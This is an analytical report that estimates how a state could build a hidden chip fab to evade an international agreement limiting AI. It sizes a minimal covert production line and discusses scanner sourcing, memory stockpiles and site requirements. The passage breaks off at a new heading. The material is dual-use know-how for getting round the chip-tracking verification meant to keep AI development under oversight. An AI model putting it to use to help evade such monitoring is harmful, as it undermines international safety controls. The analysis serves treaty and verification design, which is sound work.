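# How a state might hide a chip fab: underground sites, cover plants and dispersed production

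## What a chip fab does and why a state might hide one

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. The most capable AI systems need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few fabs can make. Several researchers have therefore proposed that states wanting to limit AI should account for existing chips and monitor the fabs that make new ones. A state could cheat on such an agreement by declaring its known fabs to inspectors while keeping another one secret. Whether that is feasible depends largely on what goes on inside a fab.

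### From wafer to AI processor

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished slice of a single silicon crystal, usually 300 millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick. It builds transistors into the wafer's surface and then stacks layers of wiring on top. Most layers go through much the same cycle. The first step is deposition, in which a machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator, often by letting gases react on the hot wafer. In lithography, a coating tool spreads a light-sensitive resist over the film, a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and a developer liquid washes part of the resist away. A plasma then etches the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. The transistor layers also need implantation, in which a beam drives ions of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the silicon to change how it conducts. Polishing flattens the surface,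 because a scanner cannot focus on a bumpy one. Cleaning removes residue and particles, and measuring tools check the result before the wafer repeats the cycle.

The most advanced wafers go through the cycle dozens of times, which takes roughly a thousand steps over about three months, including every bake, wash and inspection. Small error rates add up over that many steps. If each step spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37 percent of the chips would survive; at one in ten thousand, about 90 percent would. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Fabs do this work in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and humidity, mainly to protect the yield, since a speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip.

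After the last layer, a tester probes each chip electrically, a saw cuts up the wafer, and the good chips go on to packaging. Packaging is unusually demanding for AI processors, which do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. Manufacturers therefore place the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connect the two through a base layer of very fine wiring, which is called advanced packaging. HBM is made in different fabs with a different process, so a state that wanted to make finished AI processors in secret would need a packaging line and either a memory fab or a stockpile of memory, in addition to the processor fab.

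Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as 28 nm and 5 nm. The number once tracked the size of a transistor feature but is now only a label. Newer nodes fit more transistors on a chip and use less electricity per operation. Nvidia's largest graphics chip of 2015, made at 28 nm, had 8 billion transistors. Its H100 AI processor of 2022, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on a version of its 5 nm process, has 80 billion on a piece of silicon about a third larger. AI developers buy chips by the tens of thousands and pay for the power to run them, so they want the newest nodes, known as the leading edge. Chips from mature nodes (roughly 28 nm and larger) can do the same arithmetic, but the work takes far more chips and much more electricity.

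Lithography is a major reason leading-edge chips are hard to make. The finest deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer patterns in one exposure. A fab without EUV can still split one fine layer into several DUV exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. This adds steps and so, by the arithmetic above, lowers the yield.

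### What an agreement would require of fabs

The most developed treaty text on the subject is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban the largest AI training runs and move every sizeable group of AI chips into declared, monitored buildings. The cut-off for a sizeable group is 16 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

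Under Article VI of the draft treaty, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until it is installed in a declared building. The same rules would cover HBM production. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they can. The technical body would also oversee the closure of any monitored plant or its conversion to another product. The treaty's executive council could cap yearly output so that no member builds up enough capacity to pull ahead quickly after withdrawing.

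The draft agreement is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips under tracking, but selling the equipment would need the consent of the whole council, which at first means both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas the equipment could produce new ones for many years, and they worry about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Members would by default refuse to sell either chips or equipment to states outside the agreement. A separate article restricts research into better ways of fabricating AI chips, so a secret fab that tried to move to a newer node would probably violate that too.

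*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which companies at key points in the supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier. Inspectors would then visit the fabs, install cameras and interview staff to check that each plant has the capacity its owner claims and makes nothing unauthorised. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment. The proposals therefore focus much more on tracking chips from known fabs than on controlling the machines that could equip an unknown one.

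Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes three ways a state could make chips in secret. It could under-report what a declared fab produces, install undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or run a fab it never declared. To counter the first two, Baker proposes watching purchases of chipmaking materials and monitoring what enters and leaves the fab. Design information verification, which checks the building for secret rooms, would also help find hidden machines. Baker treats the third, an undeclared fab, as a theoretical possibility.

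### Why a hidden stock of chips might not be enough

The easier way to cheat is to hide chips that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, around a third of China's total computing power.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Both governments trace existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) an estimate that the search could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave about 1.5 percent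 that a state could hold back. Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to many of the others.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects suggests that 1.5 percent is close to the high end of the range. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide by then.

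These figures assume a lot of cooperation. Using Epoch AI's public data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be matched to the companies that own them. They expect that further investigation would still leave about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. Reducing that to 1.5 percent would require companies to share their records and governments to want the search to succeed.

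A million hidden chips is enough for a serious project by today's standards, but the stock loses value as the chips fail and age. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, calculates that a covert effort with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is several times the typical life of an AI chip. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed every year and none were replaced, a stock of 1.5 million would fall to about 890,000 after five years and 520,000 after ten, and the surviving chips would be ten years old. How outdated they would be by then depends on the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, production caps and research limits would slow the declared side too. In Plan A, the world's computing power keeps growing, so a fixed stock would become a smaller share of the total even if every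 chip survived.

If inspectors followed each new chip from the fab onward, smuggling could not easily refill the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that once new production is under control, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only at the start, because no new chips can leak out afterwards. With a secret fab, new chips would appear in no customer records and on no register, so inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

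Some cheaters might not want a hidden fab. A state that expected its secret project to succeed within three or four years could rely on the chips it already had. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more over time, which offsets some of the losses. The motive seems strongest for a state that expects the agreement to last, or that enters it with few chips to hide.

### How hard researchers think it would be

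Most people who have considered the question think a secret fab is out of reach for now. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and that their supply chain is narrow enough for critical equipment such as EUV scanners to be tracked. They think such tracking could probably prevent covert production for years, unless other ways of making chips become viable.

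Scher and colleagues come to a similar view, reporting that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processor chips. They add that most AI chips come from versions of its 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of EUV scanners, and two or three firms dominate HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten say more bluntly that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret, though they expect this to change as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

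This may well be right, but the published support for it is thin. The "very difficult" judgment is a one-line note in a long table of verification methods and is not backed by any analysis of a concealed fab. Most of the supporting facts describe today's industry, in which companies compete on cost. Elsewhere in the same work, Scher and Thiergart warn against confusing what companies do to save money with the limits of what a state could do, and they assume violators who might spend billions on evasion. A state with a secret fab would not have to match TSMC's prices or volume, and it might not need EUV. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has produced AI processors for Huawei with DUV scanners and multi-patterning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat to their argument.

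Researchers have studied hidden data centres much more closely than hidden fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how data centres of different sizes would look from the air and on the electricity grid. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They discuss covert fabs in a few sentences and say that such a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres an inspector would be looking for at the same time. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for a hidden fab.

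A state could try to hide a fab in roughly four ways. It could put the fab underground. It could run it inside a cover plant, a real, declared factory, such as an older chip fab or a display plant, whose stated product explains the cleanroom and the chemical deliveries. It could use the cleanrooms of universities and research institutes, which already own many of the same tools in small numbers. Or it could divide the process among several sites, so that none of them looks like an AI chip fab. It could also combine these methods, for instance by burying only the most recognisable part of the process.

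## How large a hidden fab would have to be

The size of a secret fab depends on how many chips the state wants from it. If the target were 100,000 H100-class processors a year, the fab could replace most of the 150,000 chips that a hidden stock of 1.5 million would lose in its first year at an annual loss rate of 10%. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000, so the fab would make about four times that many each year, and its chips would be newer and faster. The target is still much smaller than the open industry's output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and Huawei 880,000.

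### Wafers for the processors

The number of whole chips, or dies, that fit on a round wafer is roughly

N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. The H100's processor die measures 814 mm², close to the largest area a scanner can expose at once. On a 300 mm wafer the first term is 70,686 / 814 = 86.8 and the second is 942.5 / 40.3 = 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies.

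Some of those will be faulty. The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die then has A × D defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

TSMC reported about 0.1 defects per cm² for its 5 nm process early in production. At that density, the exponent is 8.14 × 0.1 = 0.814 and the yield is 44 percent, or 28 working processors per wafer. Making 100,000 processors a year would then take about 3,600 wafers, or 300 a month. At 0.2 defects per cm², the yield falls to 20 percent, or 12.6 working processors per wafer, and the fab needs about 660 wafers a month. Test wafers and packaging losses might add a tenth to either figure.

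The model slightly underestimates yield because it treats every defect as fatal. Nvidia sells H100s with some of their processing blocks switched off, so many dies with a single fault are still usable. Even so, the range of 300 to 700 wafers a month is probably about right. That is very small compared with the roughly 190,000 wafers a month that TSMC made on its 5 nm family at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

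### What it costs to do without EUV

The 20 percent case reflects China's experience. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. Tom's Hardware reports that four out of five of the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, fail. Those failures include chips that run but miss their speed or voltage targets, some of which Cambricon could use in lesser products.

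The trouble comes from multi-patterning, which a fab uses when a single exposure can't print lines close enough together. One exposure on an immersion DUV scanner, which holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, can print lines about 80 nm apart. To make finer lines, the fab etches ridges, coats them with another material, and strips the coating from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two side walls of each ridge. It then removes the ridges. This leaves two lines for every ridge, and repeating the process gives four. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

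In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, and found this quadrupling in two places. The transistor fins are about 32 nm apart, which fits a printed pattern of 128 nm divided by four, and the finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC does on N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV and needs only double patterning for its finest wires. To do this, SMIC needs more masks and more steps, and has less room for misalignment.

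SMIC's N+3 process is only loosely "5 nm". TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* describes it as significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and Epoch AI calls it a 7 nm node. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor could match TSMC's 5 nm density without EUV by extending quadruple patterning to more layers. They expect that step to be harder than the last one and to leave less margin for error.

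The extra cost matters little to a state. Epoch AI puts the price of a TSMC 5 nm wafer at about $17,500. If SMIC's premium applies to each wafer, an equivalent SMIC wafer would cost around $25,000. Each working processor would then cost about $2,000 at a 20 percent yield, compared with about $630 at TSMC's price and a 44 percent yield. An H100 sold for roughly $30,000 in 2025. A fab running a few hundred wafers a month would have higher costs than SMIC, but it could be several times more expensive and still make chips worth having.

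A more serious uncertainty is the die size behind the 20 percent yield. The phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner examined measures about 140 mm². If only 20 percent of dies that size worked, the defect density would be 1.15 per cm², and fewer than one in 10,000 H100-sized dies would work. Cambricon's figure is for AI chips, which are usually much larger than 140 mm², so the actual defect density is probably much lower.

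A chipmaker can work around a poor yield by making smaller dies, which are more likely to escape defects. According to Epoch AI, Huawei built its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, from two dies of about 665 mm² and its successor, the Ascend 950, from two of about 400 mm², probably for this reason. At the defect density that ruins four-fifths of H100-sized dies, about 45 percent of 400 mm² dies work. The Ascend 950 has only half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so the state would need 200,000 of them a year to match 100,000 H100s, but they would still take fewer wafers than 100,000 working H100-sized dies at the same defect density.

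### Falling back on 28 nm

A state that could not run N+3 in secret might use a mature node instead. Ten of Nvidia's largest 28 nm graphics chips, at about 600 mm² each, would match one H100 in transistor count. The formulas give 90 candidate chips per wafer, of which 49 would work at 0.1 defects per cm². Making a million working chips a year would take about 1,700 wafers a month.

However, the older chip ran at a little over half the H100's clock speed, so matching the H100's performance rather than its transistor count could push the requirement towards 3,400 wafers. A design made only for AI would waste less silicon. Google's first AI chip, also made at 28 nm, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on no more than 331 mm². About 21 of them would match an H100 on that measure, requiring 1,400 wafers a month. But that chip could only run trained models, and training normally needs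 higher precision, which takes more silicon.

| Chip | Candidate dies per wafer | Yield | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers a month for 100,000 H100-equivalents a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100-sized die, 0.1 defects per cm² | 63 | 44% | 28 | 300 |
| H100-sized die, 0.2 defects per cm² | 63 | 20% | 12.6 | 660 |
| Ascend 950, 0.2 defects per cm² | 143 | 45% | 16 | 520 |
| Ascend 950, 0.4 defects per cm² | 143 | 20% | 7 | 1,170 |
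| 28 nm graphics chip, 0.1 defects per cm² | 90 | 55% | 4.9 | 1,700 (up to 3,400 after allowing for speed) |

Production at 28 nm takes five to ten times as many wafers as a good 5 nm process, but only about two to five times as many as SMIC's. Each wafer is also much easier to make, because most layers need only one exposure. The larger penalty is in running the chips. Ten of the old graphics chips draw about 2.5 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for an H100, so the hidden data centre would need several times as much power and cooling.

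### Memory and packaging

Each H100 also needs HBM. The usual version has five working stacks of eight memory dies, so 100,000 processors a year take four million memory dies, plus half a million base dies that sit under the stacks and control them. A memory die of this generation measures roughly 110 mm². The formulas give 579 candidates per wafer and, at 0.1 defects per cm², 519 good ones. The memory dies therefore need about 640 wafers a month and the base dies another 80. If a tenth of the stacks fail during assembly, the total rises to 800. A state with a good logic process would need more than twice as many wafers for memory as for processors. With a 20 percent logic yield, it would need slightly more wafers for memory than for processors.

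China's memory makers are not yet that efficient. Epoch AI projects that CXMT, the largest of them, will expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, and assumes that a chip takes five months to finish once its wafer is started. It expects Huawei's share of this, plus a smaller supplier's output, to equip about 240,000 Ascend chips with 96 gigabytes each in 2026. A wafer with 519 good dies would hold over 1,000 gigabytes, but this works out to about 250 to 300 usable gigabytes per wafer. At that rate, memory for 100,000 H100s would take between 2,000 and 3,000 wafers a month.

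A state could avoid building a memory fab by stockpiling. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024. The firms will have used most of them by the end of 2026, but a stockpile of that size would supply 100,000 processors a year for two decades. The state could also use ordinary memory instead of HBM. One version of the Ascend 950 probably uses memory related to the kind found in phones, which China makes in quantity. That version has less than half the memory bandwidth of the HBM version, which slows down work that constantly reads from memory.

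Packaging adds a third line, though a less demanding one. The base layer that joins an H100 to its memory has fairly coarse wiring and is about twice the size of the processor. A wafer yields nearly 30 of them, so making 100,000 a year would take roughly 300 wafers a month. The difficulty is disguising the line as non-AI production. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of its capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's form of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A fab making advanced logic could therefore plausibly be making phone processors, while an HBM or CoWoS line is almost certainly making parts for AI chips.

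### Why the factory does not shrink with the order

Three hundred wafers a month is ten a day, and a modern scanner could expose ten wafers once each in a couple of minutes. Fedasiuk and Torres put the speed of the common ASML immersion models at 275 to 330 wafers an hour, or a theoretical 2.4 million exposures a year for one scanner running nonstop. They count more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, of which about a dozen need two or four exposures each on DUV machines. That makes about 100 exposures per wafer. A line that starts 1,000 wafers a month would therefore need 1.2 million exposures a year, half of one scanner's theoretical capacity.

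However small the fab, it needs at least one scanner and one of every other type of machine, even if some of them run for only an hour a day. A wafer passes through many kinds of furnace, deposition chamber, etcher, implanter, polisher, cleaning bath and microscope, and few of them can replace one another. An etcher set up for silicon uses different gases from one set up for insulators, and a machine that has handled copper would damage the transistors on any wafer that had not yet reached the wiring stage. The fab should also have two of each of the less reliable machines, because if it has only one, a breakdown stops the whole line.

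Below a certain output, making fewer wafers saves silicon and chemicals but hardly any equipment. For a 5 to 7 nm process, that point seems to be around 1,000 wafers a month, with perhaps 150 tools. Such a *small line* would make roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents a year on something like SMIC's process, and considerably more on TSMC's. By comparison, a *large fab* starts 30,000 wafers a month, a normal size for a commercial plant.

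| | Small line | Large fab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers per month | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| H100-equivalents per year, Ascend-type chips | 85,000–190,000 | 2.6–5.8 million |
| Immersion DUV scanners | 2 | 25–30 |
| All production and measuring tools | about 150 | about 1,200 |
| Cleanroom area | about 5,000 m² | about 60,000 m² |
| Average power | about 10 MW | about 100 MW |

All these figures except the wafer counts are estimates, and the estimates for the small line could be off by a factor of two. The large fab's floor area is based on TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, which was planned to have some 160,000 m² of cleanroom for a million wafers a year, or about 2 m² per wafer of monthly capacity. Its power is based on TSMC's company-wide consumption in 2023, about 2 megawatt-hours per wafer, with an allowance for the extra steps of an advanced process. Scaling down in proportion would give the small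 line 2,000 m² and 3 or 4 megawatts. The true figures must be higher, because 150 tools need room around them and fans, pumps and idling machines draw power however few wafers pass through.

Neither column includes memory or packaging. A state that wanted to make its own HBM in secret would need roughly one more small line, or two or three at CXMT's present efficiency.

A cleanroom of 5,000 m² is about the size of a football pitch. With the plant that serves it, the small line would be a medium-sized factory, and its floor area would not stop a determined state from building it. Floor area would be a greater obstacle for the large fab, but a fab that size seems unnecessary for this purpose for now, because it would produce several times what Huawei will make openly in 2026.

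### Where the scanners would come from

EUV lithography is the least promising option for equipping a hidden fab. Each machine costs $150 million to $400 million, and the Dutch government has blocked exports to China since 2019. China has a prototype, but it is years from production.

Immersion DUV scanners are far more common. ASML shipped 129 in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that about 90 of those went to Chinese buyers, and they estimate China's whole DUV fleet at several hundred. The two scanners in a small line would be well under one percent of that fleet. Diverting them before an agreement began would be easier than keeping them running afterwards, because they need specialist maintenance about every six months, often done on site by ASML's own engineers. A secret fab would have to train its own technicians and find its own spare parts.

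China has also had a domestic source of immersion DUV scanners since July 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that planned to build about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the company had delivered the first five by the end of July and that chipmakers were starting to test them. The scanners can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure, and multi-patterning could in principle take them to 7 nm.

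The five machines a year are a small commercial start compared with ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that volume production depends on yield, speed, reliability and overlay, which is how precisely a scanner lines up each layer with the one beneath, and outsiders have not seen how the Chinese machines perform on any of these. Overlay matters most for a hidden fab, because a small line can tolerate a slow scanner that needs frequent repair, but multi-patterning fails if the layers do not line up.

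Forecasts about commercial supply can therefore mislead. A month before the news broke, the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV for the mid-2030s, as ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports. That forecast could still be right, but five machines would equip two small lines, at least at 28 nm. Aishengna's machines could also be hard to track, since ASML's sales records would not help find them. The company has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, and Reuters was the first to identify it publicly, three years after its founding.

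The supply of materials is more limited. Chinese companies hold less than one percent of the market for the light-sensitive resist used in immersion scanners, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Resist usually keeps for only about a year, so a state could not stockpile a decade's supply as it could with memory chips.

Outsiders also know too little about China's existing fabs to notice a missing small line. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that puts comparable output for the whole country at under 20,000. The gap is 25 times the output of a small line, though different definitions may explain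 some of it. Inspectors with access to the declared fabs could get much more accurate figures.

### Whether a lower threshold brings a hidden fab within reach

Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible only once better algorithms cut the computing power that a dangerous AI system needs. An agreement would then have to lower its threshold, and a smaller and simpler fab would be enough to break it. Even so, they are not very worried, because they expect hidden data centres to become undetectable first.

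They give no sizes for the fabs, but the small line can be used to test the argument. In the proposals they compare, the strict limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 80,000 H100s for a year, close to the annual output of a small line. A run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy 80 for a year, which is three wafers' worth at a 44 percent yield.

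The number of chips falls a thousandfold between those limits, but the fab barely shrinks because it is already near its minimum size at the higher limit. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that a lower threshold makes covert production easier, but it does so mainly by making worse chips good enough. Eighty H100-equivalents at 28 nm are about 800 chips, or 16 good wafers, and a state could make those on much simpler equipment than N+3 needs.

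Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that covert fabs are infeasible today is surely true for nearly every country, because only a handful of companies can run a process of this kind. It is harder to accept for China, which would be a main party to any agreement. They base the claim on the industry's dependence on TSMC, ASML and three makers of HBM, but a small line using SMIC's process would need no EUV and no TSMC wafers, and it could draw its memory from a stockpile. The know-how is also spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to a second Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions. The remaining obstacles are packaging, skilled staff and hiding the building. These may well be enough to prevent a covert fab, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine them.

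Whether a fab or a data centre is easier to find depends on the number of chips in the data centre. A small production line draws about as much power as a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100 is far smaller than any fab, so at a very low threshold the fab is much easier to find. At 100,000 the data centre is easier to find, because a single year's output of chips would use about ten times as much power as the fab that made them. However, the state could spread those chips over many buildings more easily than it could divide up a production line.

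Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, mainly as a precaution for when thresholds are lower. The case for starting early looks stronger than they suggest, because a fab that makes a few hundred AI processors a year at 7 nm needs nearly the same set of machines as one that makes 100,000. A register of scanners, etchers and implanters would therefore stay useful however far the threshold fell, at least until 28 nm chips were good enough for AI.

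## What every fab site needs: stillness, clean air, utilities and transport

TSMC picked Phoenix for its American fabs partly because the site had reliable power, enough water, little risk of natural disasters and good transport links, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), a US government review of the project. A secret fab would need much the same things, but in a place where nobody would look for it. Exhaust, power lines and waste heat could reveal a site to outside sensors, but this section covers only what a fab needs to operate.

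### Vibration

A scanner has to align each layer of a chip with the one beneath to within a few nanometres, and an electron microscope's image blurs if the sample moves. Engineers specify how still the floor must be using limits called the generic vibration criteria. These criteria, which Gordon and Ungar helped develop, limit the floor's root-mean-square velocity (roughly, the average speed of the shaking) in narrow bands of frequency. A floor meets a criterion if its velocity stays within the limit in every band.

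| Criterion | Limit (µm/s) | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 400 | People, who can feel it |
| VC-A | 50 | Optical microscopes up to 400× |
| VC-B | 25 | Lithography and inspection of 3 µm lines |
| VC-C | 12.5 | Most lithography and inspection down to 1 µm |
| VC-D | 6.25 | Most electron microscopes and electron-beam tools |
| VC-E | 3.12 | The most sensitive laser and electron-beam systems |

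Dividing a vibration's velocity by 2π times its frequency gives the distance moved. At 10 Hz, a floor at the VC-E limit moves about 50 nanometres, more than the distance between the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 chips.

Newport's *Environmental Vibration Criteria*, a guide from a maker of optical equipment, puts the usual design target for fabs between VC-D and VC-E. The guide dates from the era of 0.3 µm lines and predicted that finer lines would need active isolation, in which sensors and motors cancel the shaking under a tool. Modern scanners have such systems built in, so fab floors have not had to become steadier at the same rate as chip features have shrunk. Daeil Systems, which sells isolation platforms, advises against using the two stricter criteria, VC-F and VC-G, as design targets. It also notes that the tool maker's installation specification overrides the general criteria.

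Most of the shaking comes from ordinary activity. In *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities*, Brownjohn lists roads, railways, nearby construction and wind as outside sources, and pumps, air handlers and people walking as inside ones. Trucks shake the ground mostly at frequencies up to 14 Hz. A floor with a higher natural frequency will not resonate with them, but it must also be heavy so that footsteps move it less. Fab floors therefore often have ribs over a metre deep.

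Even a floor like that can fall short. One formula that Brownjohn gives for the effect of a footstep is

V = C / (k × f)

where V is the floor's velocity, k is its stiffness, f is its natural frequency and C is a constant fitted to measurements in real fabs. For a proposed fab floor with a stiffness of 220 million newtons per metre, it gives 17.4 µm/s, which meets only VC-B. A simulation of the same floor gave about 8 µm/s, or VC-C. By the formula, the product of stiffness and frequency would have to be more than five times higher to reach VC-E. Brownjohn adds that finished buildings usually do better than such predictions.

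A concrete slab resting directly on firm ground avoids much of this problem because it has no span to bend. But large fabs normally put their pumps, chillers and gas treatment in a subfab, a level directly beneath the cleanroom, so that pipes can run straight up to the tools. With a slab on the ground, that equipment has to go to one side. In either layout, the most sensitive tools can stand on pedestals, stiff blocks with their own supports and a gap around them that separates them from the floor. *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* (Cheshire and Brown, 2024) also recommends separating the central utility plant from the cleanroom and hanging its pipes on springs.

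Gaps in the structure work less well below about 10 Hz, according to Brownjohn, but a platform under the tool can help at those frequencies. Daeil Systems measured the floor under an electron-beam inspection tool at a fab of Hua Hong, the Chinese chipmaker that is licensing SMIC's newest processes. The floor's vibration reached 9.03 µm/s at 6.3 Hz, which failed the VC-D vibration limit. Daeil's platform cut this to 1.10 µm/s, with the tool switched off. Daeil was reporting on its own product, but the result suggests that a site with a mediocre floor can still run demanding equipment.

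The Tainan science park in Taiwan faced a much worse vibration problem. A planned high-speed railway would pass within 200 metres of parts of the park, and the Taipei Times (2001) reported that many firms considered the expected vibration of about 68 decibels far beyond acceptable limits. On the decibel scale in Newport's table, that would be ten times the VC-D limit. The railway went ahead anyway, and TSMC later put Fab 18, its main 5 nm plant, in the same park.

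Vibration therefore rules out a workshop beside a busy railway or a quarry that is still blasting, but few other places. In a small line, only the two scanners and perhaps a few dozen measuring tools need VC-D or better. A secret packaging line would also need some vibration control. Tata Consulting Engineers' *Why Vibration Isolation Matters in Semiconductor Fabs and OSAT Facilities* describes newer packaging methods as approaching the requirements of fabs.

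### Particles and vapours

The international standard for cleanrooms, ISO 14644-1, grades air by the number of particles in a cubic metre. Engineering ToolBox's *Clean Rooms* gives its formula:

C = 10ᴺ × (0.1 / D)²·⁰⁸

Here N is the class, D is a particle size in micrometres, and C is the largest permitted number of particles of that size or bigger. For class 5 and particles of 0.5 µm, the formula gives 100,000 × 0.2²·⁰⁸ = 3,517, which the table in *ISO 14644-1:2015(E)* rounds to 3,520. Class 5 also allows 100,000 particles of 0.1 µm or more. Each step down in class number cuts the permitted count tenfold, so class 1 allows ten particles of 0.1 µm or more.

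The classes cover only particles between 0.1 and 5 µm, although a 0.05 µm particle could bridge two neighbouring wires on an N+3 chip. Chemical contamination also matters to a chipmaker, but ISO states that the classification cannot describe the chemical nature of the particles, and it does not count gases.

Gases can do as much harm as dust. Engineers call them airborne molecular contamination, and a few parts per billion can cause trouble. Ammonia neutralises the acid that develops the pattern in modern resists, so the printed lines are misshapen. Acid vapours corrode copper wiring. Organic vapours from sealants, plastics and cleaning fluids settle on wafers and lenses, where ultraviolet light can bake them into a film. Particle filters don't stop these gases, so fabs add filters of activated carbon or other materials that bind the molecules. Builders also choose their materials carefully,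 since paint gives off solvents and fresh concrete gives off ammonia.

Fabs protect wafers from both dangers by keeping them out of the room's air. A sealed plastic carrier called a front-opening unified pod (FOUP) holds up to 25 wafers. It docks against a tool and its door opens into a small enclosure with its own filtered air, where a robot takes the wafers out one at a time. Many fabs also flush the carriers with nitrogen to drive out moisture, oxygen and the vapours that freshly etched wafers give off. This slows corrosion and lets wafers wait somewhat longer between steps.

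In a large fab, robots carry the pods along tracks under the ceiling, and Cheshire and Brown note that the roof structure must bear the extra load. A small line could do without the robots. It would start 40 full carriers a month, and even if each made a thousand trips, that would be 55 trips an hour. Staff could move the carriers on carts, which would save ceiling height and a lot of software.

### Could a fab do without the cleanroom?

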